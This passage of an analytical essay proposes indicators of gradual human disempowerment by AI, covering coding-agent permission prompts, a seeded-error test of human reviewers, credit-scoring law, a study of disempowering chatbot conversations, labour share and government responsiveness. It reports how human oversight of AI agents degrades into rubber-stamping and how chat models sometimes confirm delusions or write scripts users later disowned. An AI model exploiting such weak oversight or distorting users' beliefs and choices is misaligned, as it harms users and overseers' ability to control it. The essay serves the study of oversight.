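Software that acts on its own raises the same problem many times an hour. AI coding agents write programs and run commands on a user's computer, often asking permission before each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these permission prompts. It also reports that users start 25% of interactive sessions with the prompts switched off, and that 62% of users have at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

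An earlier Anthropic study, reported by The Decoder, found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users did so more often, but they also interrupted the agent more, at about 9% compared with 5% for new users. Some of them may have stopped checking every step because they were watching the work as a whole.

Users approve 97% of the agent's commands but reject 39% of the plans it proposes before starting work. The high approval rate doesn't show that they have lost control, since most of the commands are probably harmless. Users who reject that many plans are still directing the agent, and it might be reasonable for them to pay less attention to individual commands.

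But some of the damage happens when users approve individual commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). A prompt typically shows the command but not its effect on the user's files. Permission to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but it authorises whatever code the script contains. Users who read every prompt carefully could still approve a command they would have refused if they had understood it.

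Habit and fatigue also raise the approval rate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approvals as growing trust, because they may come from tiredness or pressure to deliver. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests, as a hypothesis for later testing, that the demands of supervision lead developers to approve code they do not fully understand.

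### Planting mistakes

In a seeded-error test, the tester slips known mistakes into a reviewer's cases and counts how many the reviewer catches. This measures *d* directly, because the tester knows which cases are wrong. It also avoids the main fault of the override rate, which can fall just because the software improves.

Anthropic ran a large test of this kind. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

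The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. People reject about 3% of prompts in ordinary use, and rejecting that share at random would catch only about 3% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts, so a ten-minute test would have overstated their catch rate.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The human testers stopped only 6 that it allowed, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The testers therefore added about half a percentage point. This is close to a direct measurement of nominal control because it compares the outcome with and without the person.

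The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer, which may have made them careless. They also knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it was explaining why it would make the automated check the default for new sessions on most plans from 14 August. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Willison agrees that people who have to click "OK" every few steps will not behave safely, but points out that the automated check still missed 11% of the commands.

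Anthropic's response to the test matters for gradual disempowerment. An organisation that finds its reviewers catch 13.6% of dangerous actions can give them fewer and clearer prompts, or remove them from the process. Removing them may well be safer, and users lose little control that they were exercising. Users can also add their own rules to Claude Code's automated check or switch back to manual approval. But if every institution responded by removing its reviewers, good tests of human oversight would speed up the replacement of humans.

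A workable version for the benefits office might mix 100 invented claims with planted errors into about 8,000 real ones each month. If officials caught 80 of them, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points. That is precise enough to monitor the office but not to rank its staff, since each of the forty officials would see only about 30 planted errors a year. The office would also need a second team to re-examine some of the drafts that officials rejected, to estimate *f*, because otherwise an official could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

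Seeded errors test only whether people catch the mistakes that testers think of. If everyone in the office misunderstands a housing rule and the software contains the same mistake, nobody will plant that error. Reviewers also can't catch errors in claims that never reach them. The office could check for those errors by sending officials a random sample of the claims that the software did not select for investigation.

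### Time, reasons and appeals

The time people take over each decision is easier to measure, because the software can log when an official opens and signs a file. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites documented cases from active conflict in which officers approved the output of AI targeting systems after as little as twenty seconds, which they spent mainly on confirming a demographic characteristic. They neither examined nor understood how the system had classified the target.

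A very short signing time is strong evidence that an official did not read the file, but a long one is only weak evidence that they did. If a file takes at least eight minutes to read, an official who signs it after forty seconds has not read it, but one who signs after eight minutes may have been on the phone. Comparing easy and difficult claims would help. Officials who respond to what is in the files should spend longer on the difficult ones, so spending forty seconds on every claim is a worse sign than a low average.

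Reviewers with less time catch fewer errors, partly because they can look up less. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted wrong figures in financial briefs, which an AI reviewer then checked against company filings. With one lookup the reviewer caught about a third of the errors, and with nine it caught all of them. The experiment didn't test people, but an official with time to check only one fact out of nine faces a similar limit.

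Written reasons can show whether somebody thought about a case, but many offices would ask for them only when an official disagrees with the software, which makes agreeing easier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a reason for agreement as well, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. However, an official can ask an AI system to write the reason. An auditor could look for reasons that mention something in the file that the summary left out, although software with access to the whole file could eventually supply those too.

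Appeals bring in evidence from outside the office, but their success rate is hard to interpret. Suppose the office wrongly refuses 100 people, 50 appeal and 25 win. The success rate is 50%. If a confusing new form cuts this to 10 appeals and 5 wins, the rate is still 50%, but 95 people instead of 75 go without money they are owed. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that people may not appeal because they don't know how or because they fear the consequences. It suggests testing whether the procedure is accessible and checking that a different person re-examines the case.

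An appeal panel that uses the same software as the first official might repeat the original mistake, even though different people are deciding. The reversal rate would then fall even if the first decisions had not improved. The office could avoid both problems by having officials re-decide a random sample of refusals, including ones that nobody appealed, without seeing the software's score.

### The pressure to sign

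A serious objection to these tests is that they locate the fault in the reviewer when it often lies in the organisation. An official may see that a draft is wrong and sign it anyway, because a correction takes half an hour and management expects a decision every six minutes. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight" and treats them as a problem of organisational control as well as human attention.

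*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) sets out four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. In the benefits office, officials must be able to change the outcome, understand what they are looking at, stay focused, and want to do the job properly. A seeded-error test in a training room checks their understanding and, partly, their focus. It would miss an official who knows they will lose a promotion if they override the software too often.

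Planting the errors in ordinary work without warning would capture more of this pressure. The office could compare the results with those from the same test in a quiet room with no targets. If officials caught 70% of the errors in the quiet room and 30% at their desks, they would have the skill but lack the time or incentive to use it, and more training would waste money. If they caught 30% in both places, the problem would more likely be their skills, perhaps weakened by disuse, or how the software presents the evidence.

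This doesn't fully answer the objection, because an official who spots an error might still be unable to correct it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends checking afterwards whether reviewers could change outcomes. The office could look for rejected drafts that a supervisor approved the next day. A planted claim also cannot reproduce the pressure that comes with a particular real claim, such as one a minister has promised to be tough on.

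### A credit score that was already a decision

European courts have had to decide whether having a human at the end of an automated process makes a legal difference. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having a person approve whatever the software recommends.

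The EU's highest court, the CJEU, limited that option in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose how it weighted the data, citing trade secrecy. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

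On 7 December 2023 the court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it did not have the information. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless it falls under an exception, such as a national law that authorises it and protects the people affected.

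The court based its ruling on what settles the outcome rather than on who signs, which brings the ruling unusually close to the idea of nominal control. As a measure, it is weakest in its evidence that banks followed the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that it was less clear whether a score could count as a decision, and that the court relied on the referring court's description of how lenders behaved. A high rate of agreement is as ambiguous as a low override rate, since a bank's own staff might have refused nearly all of the same people without the score. A researcher could test whether loan officers follow the score by giving them files that differ only in the score, and others that differ only in the applicant's income. If changing the score changed the decision but changing the income did not, the score would be determining the outcome.

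On paper, the EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) explains that Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether a human was part of the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk AI systems. A person who rubber-stamps every output could therefore satisfy the GDPR's wording but not the AI Act's. High-risk systems include many that control access, such as software that screens job applicants or scores credit.

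This duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the timetable. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the duties that moved to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The reasons given in the amending law are delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The law also softened a separate duty on organisations, from ensuring their staff's understanding of AI to supporting it.

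The delay leaves time to define "effectively" in numbers. A standard could require unannounced seeded-error tests and publication of the results. If it requires only a named overseer and a written procedure, the benefits office could comply without changing anything.

### People who hand over their own decisions

People can also lose control of decisions that are theirs alone. *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues, is the largest attempt to measure this. It analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, from one week in December 2025.

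The study calls people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince them that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above a landscape they care about, or draft a public comment that misstates their position. In the last case, they may understand the facts and their own values and still sign something they don't believe.

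A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe.

| Type of potential | What counts as severe |
|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies invented information |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI |
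| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life |

They separately rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability.

One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest. In a comparison with human labels, the filter kept almost 90% of the conversations rated moderate or severe, and over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human's. Agreement within one level is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation except the severe ones.

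According to Anthropic's summary of the study, severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild potential was far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each type. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with under 1% for software development.

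Rates this low are sensitive to small mistakes. If the model wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe reality distortion, about two thirds of the reported severe cases would be false alarms. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise. They also note that even a low rate affects many people. With 100 million conversations a day, 1 in 1,300 would be about 76,000 conversations.

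Direct signs of harm were rarer still. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, they had acted in a way that did not fit their values, and some said so afterwards, for example by writing "it wasn't me" about a message that Claude had drafted. Both figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never return to the chat to say so.

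In most of the worrying conversations, people asked Claude what to do or say and often accepted a complete script, without Claude pushing them to. Someone who sends a break-up message exactly as Claude wrote it resembles the official who signs a draft, except that the sender is under no pressure from a manager or a target.

To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot explain all of the increase. However, people who leave feedback are not typical users, and the mix of people who do so may have changed. As models make fewer basic errors, for instance, fewer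 people will complain about them, and emotional conversations will make up more of the sample. The rise is a reason to keep measuring, but it may not hold for users in general.

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average. Approval dropped below average when there were signs that they had acted against their values or adopted a value judgement that was not their own. It stayed above average when they had acted on a false belief, presumably because they still believed it. So satisfaction surveys could miss this kind of disempowerment or even count it as a success. Training models on human preferences, as AI companies do, could also reward disempowering answers. In a test on 360 artificial prompts, one of Anthropic's standard preference models, which score answers during training, did not encourage such answers much, but it did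 not discourage them either.

The study measures individuals within a single chat. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from following anyone across conversations, and the data cover only one company's consumer service. The study also measures almost nothing about institutions. If an official asked Claude to tidy up a refusal letter, the chat would probably be rated "none", because the task is technical and no personal values are at stake, even if software had already decided the claim. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. A country whose citizens all had clear beliefs and acted on their own values could still have a government that no longer needed to listen to them.

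| Signal | Can anyone observe it? | Can people game it? | Does anyone already track it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Yes, from software logs | Yes, by making trivial changes | Some suppliers do, but few institutions publish it |
| Share of seeded errors caught | Yes, if the institution allows the test | Yes, by planting obvious errors or warning staff | Only in occasional studies |
| Answers before and after seeing AI advice | Yes, if people record their own answer first | Yes, by guessing what the software will say | Hardly anywhere outside research |
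| Time per decision | Yes, from software logs | Yes, by leaving files open | Rarely in public |
| Reasons for agreeing | Yes | Yes, by having AI write them | Hardly anywhere |
| Appeal reversals | Yes, where appeal bodies publish results | Yes, by making appeals harder | Often, but seldom with a record of AI use |
| Agent actions approved without review | Mostly by the supplier | Yes, by changing which actions need approval | Yes, Anthropic has published figures |
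| How closely final decisions follow a score | Yes, if the institution opens its records | Yes, by adding factors that rarely matter | No official series |
| Disempowerment potential in chats | Only by the AI company | Yes, by redefining the levels | Anthropic has, for late 2024 to late 2025 |

An office that can add only one new measurement should probably test whether signers catch errors planted without warning, because the result depends much less on how often the software is wrong than an override rate does. Appeal records are weaker evidence, but many of them began before the software was introduced, so they can provide a baseline that no new test can.

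## Whether institutions still need people and answer to them

The officials in the benefits office could catch every planted error even if their government no longer responded to what claimants want. How responsive a government is depends partly on whether it still needs people, because those it needs can put pressure on it by striking, emigrating or refusing to serve.

People could lose leverage over institutions years before those institutions become less responsive to them. A government that no longer needed its workers' taxes would still face elections and courts, and its officials would keep their habits for a while. Measuring how much institutions need people might therefore give early warning, though the warning will be false if elections and courts are enough to keep governments responsive. Measuring responsiveness tracks the loss more directly but may detect it too late.

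### Labour's share of income

Labour's share is the percentage of output that workers receive as pay and benefits. For US businesses outside farming, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at a preliminary 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share was around 63% for much of the late twentieth century, according to *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), an analysis by New York Fed economists in Liberty Street Economics. Businesses outside farming produce about three quarters of US GDP, so neither figure is comparable with the whole-economy share that Kulveit and colleagues cite.

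Small movements in the series mean little. BLS (2026) first put the second-quarter share at 52.8%. The index in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) implies a revised figure of about 53.4%, and a share of about 53.9% a year before the latest quarter. That one revision was more than half as large as the fall over the year to the latest quarter.

A simple formula helps to show what moves the share. econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, a post by the economist Jared Bernstein, gives it as

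change in labour share = growth in pay − inflation − growth in productivity

In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose 4.5% and productivity rose 2.1%, while the labour share fell by 1.6% of its value. The prices businesses charge must therefore have risen by about 4.0%. If they had risen by only 2.4%, the labour share would have stayed level with the same technology in use, so a price rise from an oil shock can lower the share just as a new machine can.

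*Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis, 2024) reviews several longer-term causes of the decline in labour's share of income, including technology, higher markups, the concentration of business in fewer firms, and globalisation. Some of the decline also comes from labour income being reclassified as capital income. *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2022) attributes a third of the fall in the US corporate labour share between 1978 and 2017 to tax rules that led firms to change their legal form. A doctor who owns a practice, for example, may do the same work as before but take the money as profit instead of wages. Marginal Revolution's *Capital Gains Can Be Labor Income* (2026) adds that when employees are given shares that later rise in value, some of their pay tends to count as capital income.

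AI's effect is hard to detect in these figures. Liberty Street Economics reports that the decline since the pandemic happened within industries, rather than through business moving to industries that employ fewer people. AI replacing shop staff or accountants would produce that pattern, but the declines of 1999–2004 and 2007–2012 also followed it, long before language models could have been the cause. Using figures up to the first quarter of 2026, the data company Haver Analytics (2026) wrote that the expected AI-driven fall "hasn't happened yet". The share has since dropped by about a percentage point, but two quarters are too few to overturn that judgement.

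A falling labour share also does not have to make workers poorer. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the decline accounted for 16% of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019, because automation raised output by more than it reduced labour's share. The share is therefore a better measure of workers' leverage than wages are. It is still a rough measure, because the engineers who keep a power grid running could stop the economy in an afternoon even though they may receive a tiny fraction of national income.

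### Where public money comes from

The share of public revenue that comes from work is a more direct measure of whether the state needs workers. In the EU, taxes on labour, including social contributions, supplied 51.5% of tax revenue in 2024, down from 51.9% in 2014. According to the European Commission's *Annual Report on Taxation 2026* (2026), they have supplied more than half every year since 1995. In 2024, the share ranged from 36.5% in Croatia to 57.4% in Sweden.

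These totals include income tax on pensions and benefits. People without jobs paid 11.6% of the EU's labour taxes in 2024, so current work supplied about 45.5% of all revenue. Consumption taxes supplied another 26.8%, and workers pay much of that when they spend their wages. An ageing population could keep the official labour tax figure steady while the number of workers contributing to it shrank.

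Policy can change the labour share of revenue substantially, even without AI. In Cyprus, it rose by 8.2 percentage points in ten years, mostly because the government raised social contributions and added a new one for health care. In the Netherlands, it fell by 5.2 points as contributions shrank and more people became self-employed. Inflation also raises revenue from labour when governments leave tax thresholds unchanged, because pay rises then push people into higher tax bands.

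US dependence on workers for tax revenue can appear to rise or fall depending on which receipts are counted. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) reports that individual income and payroll taxes supplied 85% of federal receipts from October to April, down from 87% a year earlier. The share fell because tariffs had more than tripled customs duties. Without those duties, it rose from 88% to 90%, because corporate tax receipts fell by 23%. Rich states show no sign yet of funding themselves from AI profits. Taxing AI companies' profits would probably mean relying on corporate income tax, which brought in only 11.9% of revenue across the OECD in 2023, according to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025).

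Income tax falls on dividends and rent as well as pay, so it needs to be separated by source. The OECD (2025) did this for the first time for 29 countries, mostly from samples of tax returns, and found that employees' pay was the largest source in all of them. In most of these countries, pay's share had fallen since 2011, while the shares from capital and self-employment had risen (OECD summary, 2025). However, self-employed people still work, and in Poland they supply 37.9% of income tax. The OECD's method also treats stock options as pay, so a shift towards paying staff in shares could lower labour's measured share of income while leaving its share of tax unchanged.

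### A state that no longer needs its workers' taxes

Suppose a state raises £100 billion a year, half of it from taxes on work, and needs £80 billion to pay its police, soldiers, pensioners and lenders. If workers withheld more than £20 billion, or 40% of the taxes they pay, the state could not cover these bills. That would take an enormous tax strike, but ministers have to consider the possibility.

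Over the next fifteen years, AI systems take over much of the work. Taxes on work fall to £20 billion and taxes on AI companies rise by £30 billion, so total revenue is unchanged. If every worker now stopped paying, the state would still have its £80 billion. Labour's share of revenue has fallen by three fifths, from 50% to 20%, but workers have lost all their power to stop the state by refusing to pay.

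Whether workers can cause a crisis by withholding tax depends on the state's unavoidable bills. If a state collected £100 billion, £20 billion of it from workers, and its unavoidable bills came to £90 billion, workers could still cause a crisis by withholding more than half of what they pay. A good indicator would therefore compare revenue from work with the amount of revenue the state could do without, though few governments publish that amount.

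The leverage has also moved from workers to somebody else. If three AI companies pay the extra £30 billion between them, they could together leave the state £10 billion short, which all the workers in the country could not do. This would give the companies' owners power, at least while they controlled the companies.

The state's reason to invest in people could weaken even sooner. Suppose the state spends £1,000 on a training course that raises a worker's pay by £5,000 a year, and takes 30% of the increase in tax. It recovers the cost within the first year. If competition from AI cuts the pay rise to £500, recovering the cost takes nearly seven years. People already in work would go on paying tax, so labour's share of revenue could stay near 50% for some time after training new workers had stopped being worthwhile, and none of these changes would by itself alter an election result.

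### Clerks, soldiers and the power to refuse

States also need people to carry out decisions. Governments employ about 18% of all workers in OECD countries on average, but many of these workers are teachers and nurses, so the share is a poor guide to how many people it takes to run an administration. Headcounts also change for political reasons. US federal employment fell by about 11% between October 2024 and January 2026, according to official jobs figures, largely because the Trump administration pushed staff to leave. And an agency can cut its staff while paying contractors to do the same work.

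Staff numbers in security have a similar problem. The United States had more than two million people on active military duty in the late 1980s and has about 1.3 million now, mainly because the Cold War ended. Hanson and Sigman also found only weak correlations between staff numbers and state capacity, which is another reason to be cautious about using staff numbers.

In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had around 91,000 full-time staff for a population of about 16 million, or roughly one for every 180 people, and also relied on well over 100,000 informers. The Stasi needed that many people to listen to calls and read letters. Software can now transcribe and sort conversations, so a similar state might need only a small fraction of the staff.

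A more informative measure would be the number of people who would have to refuse to stop a particular operation. Suppose a city needs at least 1,400 of its 2,000 police officers to clear a protest from a square, so the operation fails if 601 refuse. If fifty drone operators could do the same job, and at least 35 were needed, 16 refusals would stop it. As on the shrinking hospital board, far fewer people have influence, though each has more of it. The government would also find it much easier to choose fifty loyal operators than 2,000 loyal officers.

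Armies and police forces could estimate this number in exercises, but they have little reason to publish it. A parliament could ask for a cruder figure, such as the smallest staff each security service needs to keep operating for a month.

### What oil revenue did to governments

Oil states are the nearest thing to a test of whether governments that need less tax from their people answer to them less. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that reliance on oil exports predicted a lower democracy score five years later, after allowing for income, earlier regime type, the size of the Muslim population and OECD membership. A state as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 would score about 1.5 points lower on a ten-point scale because of oil alone.

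Ross found some support for three explanations. Oil governments can tax lightly and spend generously, which reduces demands for accountability. They can also spend more on repression. And oil wealth may not bring the education and specialised jobs that help people organise. Only the first explanation closely matches the argument about tax. In a 2004 paper on the same number of countries over the same years, Ross found that states tended to become more democratic when taxes rose relative to the services people received, but not when taxes rose relative to income. People living on generous payments from AI profits would pay little tax relative to what they received, so they would put little pressure on the state to become more democratic.

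Comparing countries can mislead because Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Some countries may also rely on oil *because* bad government stopped other industries from growing. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed countries over long periods, in some cases from before they produced any oil. They tested whether a country became less democratic as its reliance on resources grew, and whether its level of democracy fell behind that of neighbours without such resources. They found no general tendency for resources to cause authoritarian rule, and many of their tests pointed slightly the other way.

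Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the long period covered by Haber and Menaldo's data hid a change. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry and began to collect the money themselves. Using the same data, Andersen and Ross found that oil hindered democracy after that change but not before it. The reply is convincing about timing, but it means the resource curse depends on a few decades and on who owned the wells.

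That condition matters for AI because private companies own most advanced AI systems, so a government would have to tax those companies. Unlike an oil field, their profits can be moved abroad, so the government might have to bargain with a handful of firms. A state that owned its AI systems would be more like the oil states after the 1970s.

Other differences make AI look worse. Oil replaces tax revenue, but oil states still need clerks, soldiers and people to do nearly everything else. AI could reduce all of these needs at once, and we can't learn from oil states what would happen then. More reassuringly, oil seems to have done more to help authoritarian governments survive than to destroy established democracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and several old democracies are among the countries likely to collect the most AI revenue early on.

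These studies also use regime ratings, which mostly reflect whether elections are free and rulers face limits. Elections continue in the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so a country could keep a perfect score throughout. Even a firm finding about oil and democracy ratings would therefore be only indirect evidence about whether institutions become less responsive to people.

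### Whether policy follows opinion

Political scientists measure responsiveness by comparing what people say they want in surveys with what governments later do. A match at one moment is weak evidence. If 60% of people support a rent cap and the law contains one, the government may have listened to them or may have had its own reasons. The evidence is stronger if support drops to 30% and the government then repeals the cap, especially if policy follows opinion in this way on many issues.

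The best-known study is *Testing Theories of American Politics* by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific policy change, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and those at the 90th percentile, and recorded which major interest groups were for or against it.

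Taken alone, middle-income support predicted policy adoption fairly well, with a coefficient of 0.64. The coefficient is roughly how much the chance of adoption rises as support goes from its lowest level to its highest. When Gilens and Page added affluent people and interest groups to the model, the middle-income coefficient dropped to 0.03, while the coefficients were 0.76 for affluent people and 0.56 for interest groups. Middle-income Americans often got what they wanted, but apparently only because richer people wanted it too.

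Critics have raised several good objections. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the middle and the rich agreed on 1,594 of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich had only a small advantage, getting their way 53% of the time to the middle's 47%. Peter Enns (2015) pointed out that even when the two groups' levels of support for a policy differ, they tend to rank policies in the same order, so a government that followed only the middle would produce much the same results. Omar Bashir (2015) noted that the full model explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

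When ordinary and rich people want the same policies, it is hard to tell whose wishes count. Gilens and Page acknowledge that ordinary people may be getting "democracy by coincidence", meaning they get what they want only because rich people want it too. That could still be valuable protection, since rich people breathe the same air and also have elderly parents. If influence passed to organisations run largely by AI systems, there would be less reason to expect their interests to overlap with ordinary people's.

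Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw (2018) used a different method and got a more encouraging result. They tracked opinion and policy in the American states from 1936 to 2014, and found that states whose residents held more liberal views later moved towards more liberal policies. The response was slow in any one year but added up, and it had grown stronger since the 1930s.

The baseline is disputed, and on one prominent estimate it is already close to zero. Gilens and Page's coefficient is therefore almost useless as a warning sign, because it cannot fall much further. The share of disagreements with the rich that middle-income people win has more room to fall, but 185 disagreements over 22 years is only about eight a year, and the result of each can take up to four years. A fall from 47% to 30% could take a decade to establish. Caughey and Warshaw's approach seems the best to continue,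 because its long series began well before AI and covers fifty governments.

Every version of the method has trouble with changes in opinion that AI causes. If chatbots persuaded people to want whatever their government was about to do, policy would seem to follow opinion closely. Surveys also miss proposals that nobody thought to ask about, which is the agenda-control problem again.

### Laws that people can follow

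People can hardly demand a change to rules they don't understand. Kulveit and colleagues suggested the complexity of legislation as a proxy, and researchers can measure it by counting words, layers of sections and subsections, and references between provisions.

In *Complex societies and the growth of the law*, Daniel Katz, Corinna Coupette and colleagues (2020) applied such measures to federal legislation in the United States and Germany from 1994 to 2018. In both countries the law became much longer and more interconnected. They traced most of the growth to the welfare state and the taxes that pay for it. The proxy was therefore rising strongly before AI could have drafted any of these laws, and it rose partly because governments were doing more for people.

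Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson (2022) found that contracts are hard to understand largely because they use unfamiliar words and insert clauses into the middle of sentences, more than because the ideas are specialised. AI systems could rewrite such sentences in plain language. They could also make long, complicated laws easy to write, and explain them well enough that nobody bothers to simplify them.

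Testing people directly would be better than counting words. Researchers could give people a benefit rule and a short description of a family, then ask whether the family qualifies. One group would work alone and another would use an AI assistant. If the share answering correctly fell from 70% to 40% over ten years in the first group and rose from 80% to 95% in the second, people with an assistant would understand the law better than before, but they would depend on the assistant's supplier to know their own rights. The gap between the two groups would be worth publishing every year.

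### People the state already does without

Welfare states are the most obvious objection to measuring how much institutions need people. They spend heavily on pensioners, children and people too ill to work, few of whom could hurt the economy by going on strike. The European Commission cites a projection that spending on public pensions in the EU will rise from 11.4% of GDP in 2022 to 12.2% in 2036. This spending is hard to explain if governments look after people only because they need them.

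Groups such as pensioners are protected partly by allies whose work gives them leverage. Workers have parents, expect to grow old themselves, and would resist a state that abandoned its pensioners. If nobody's work mattered, this indirect protection would weaken for everybody at once. Votes also protect these groups, separately from the leverage of their allies.

Thomas Fujiwara's 2015 study of electronic voting in Brazil is unusually good evidence that politicians do more for people whose votes they have to count. Paper ballots were so difficult to fill in that many people with little schooling cast invalid votes by mistake. Brazil introduced simpler voting machines in stages, and in 1998 only places with more than 40,500 registered voters had them. Comparing places just above and below that line showed that the machines greatly increased the number of valid votes. These voters' economic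 position had not changed, but as the machines spread, states shifted spending towards public health care, which poorer people use most, and less educated mothers had fewer underweight babies.

The objection therefore refutes the claim that people without economic leverage have no influence, but it is weaker evidence that votes alone would be enough. Brazil's poorer voters still worked, paid taxes and had relatives in the police, and the politicians competing for their votes needed a functioning workforce. No country has yet held elections when the state needed almost nobody, so both kinds of signal are worth keeping.

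| Signal | Can anyone observe it? | Can people game it? | Does anyone already track it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Yes, though revisions are large | Partly, by taking pay as profit | Yes, in the US since 1947 |
| Share of public revenue from work | Yes, but splitting income tax takes estimates | Partly, by reclassifying income | Yes, in the EU since 1995 |
| Staff in administration and security | Mostly, except in secret services | Yes, by using contractors | Yes, as headcounts |
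| Refusals needed to stop an operation | Rarely, since it takes exercises or inside knowledge | Yes, by keeping staff who have nothing to do | No public series |
| Policy change after a change in opinion | Yes, but years later | Partly, by influencing what surveys ask | Only in academic studies |
| Length and interconnection of laws | Yes | Yes, by moving rules into guidance | In research, for a few countries |
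| Understanding of rules with and without AI | Yes, by testing people | Yes, by choosing easy rules | Hardly anywhere |

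## How the indicators can be gamed, and whether they can be combined

So far the benefits office has had no reason to cheat. Suppose the government published every office's results and cut the budgets of those that scored badly. Managers would then want to raise their scores as easily as possible, and the easiest way might not give officials or claimants any more influence.

### Four ways to lose a measure

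The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that statistical patterns tend to break down "once pressure is placed upon" them to control something. The social scientist Donald Campbell made a similar point, arguably earlier, about the corruption of social indicators. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

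The regressional kind can occur without dishonesty, because selecting the highest scores also selects for luck. Suppose benefits offices catch 80% of planted errors on average, and their true rates typically differ from this by about 4 percentage points. In a test with 100 planted errors, chance would typically shift an office's score by about the same amount. If an office scores 90%, about half of its 10-point lead over the average is probably luck, and its true rate is probably nearer 85%. Planting more errors would shrink this effect but never remove it.

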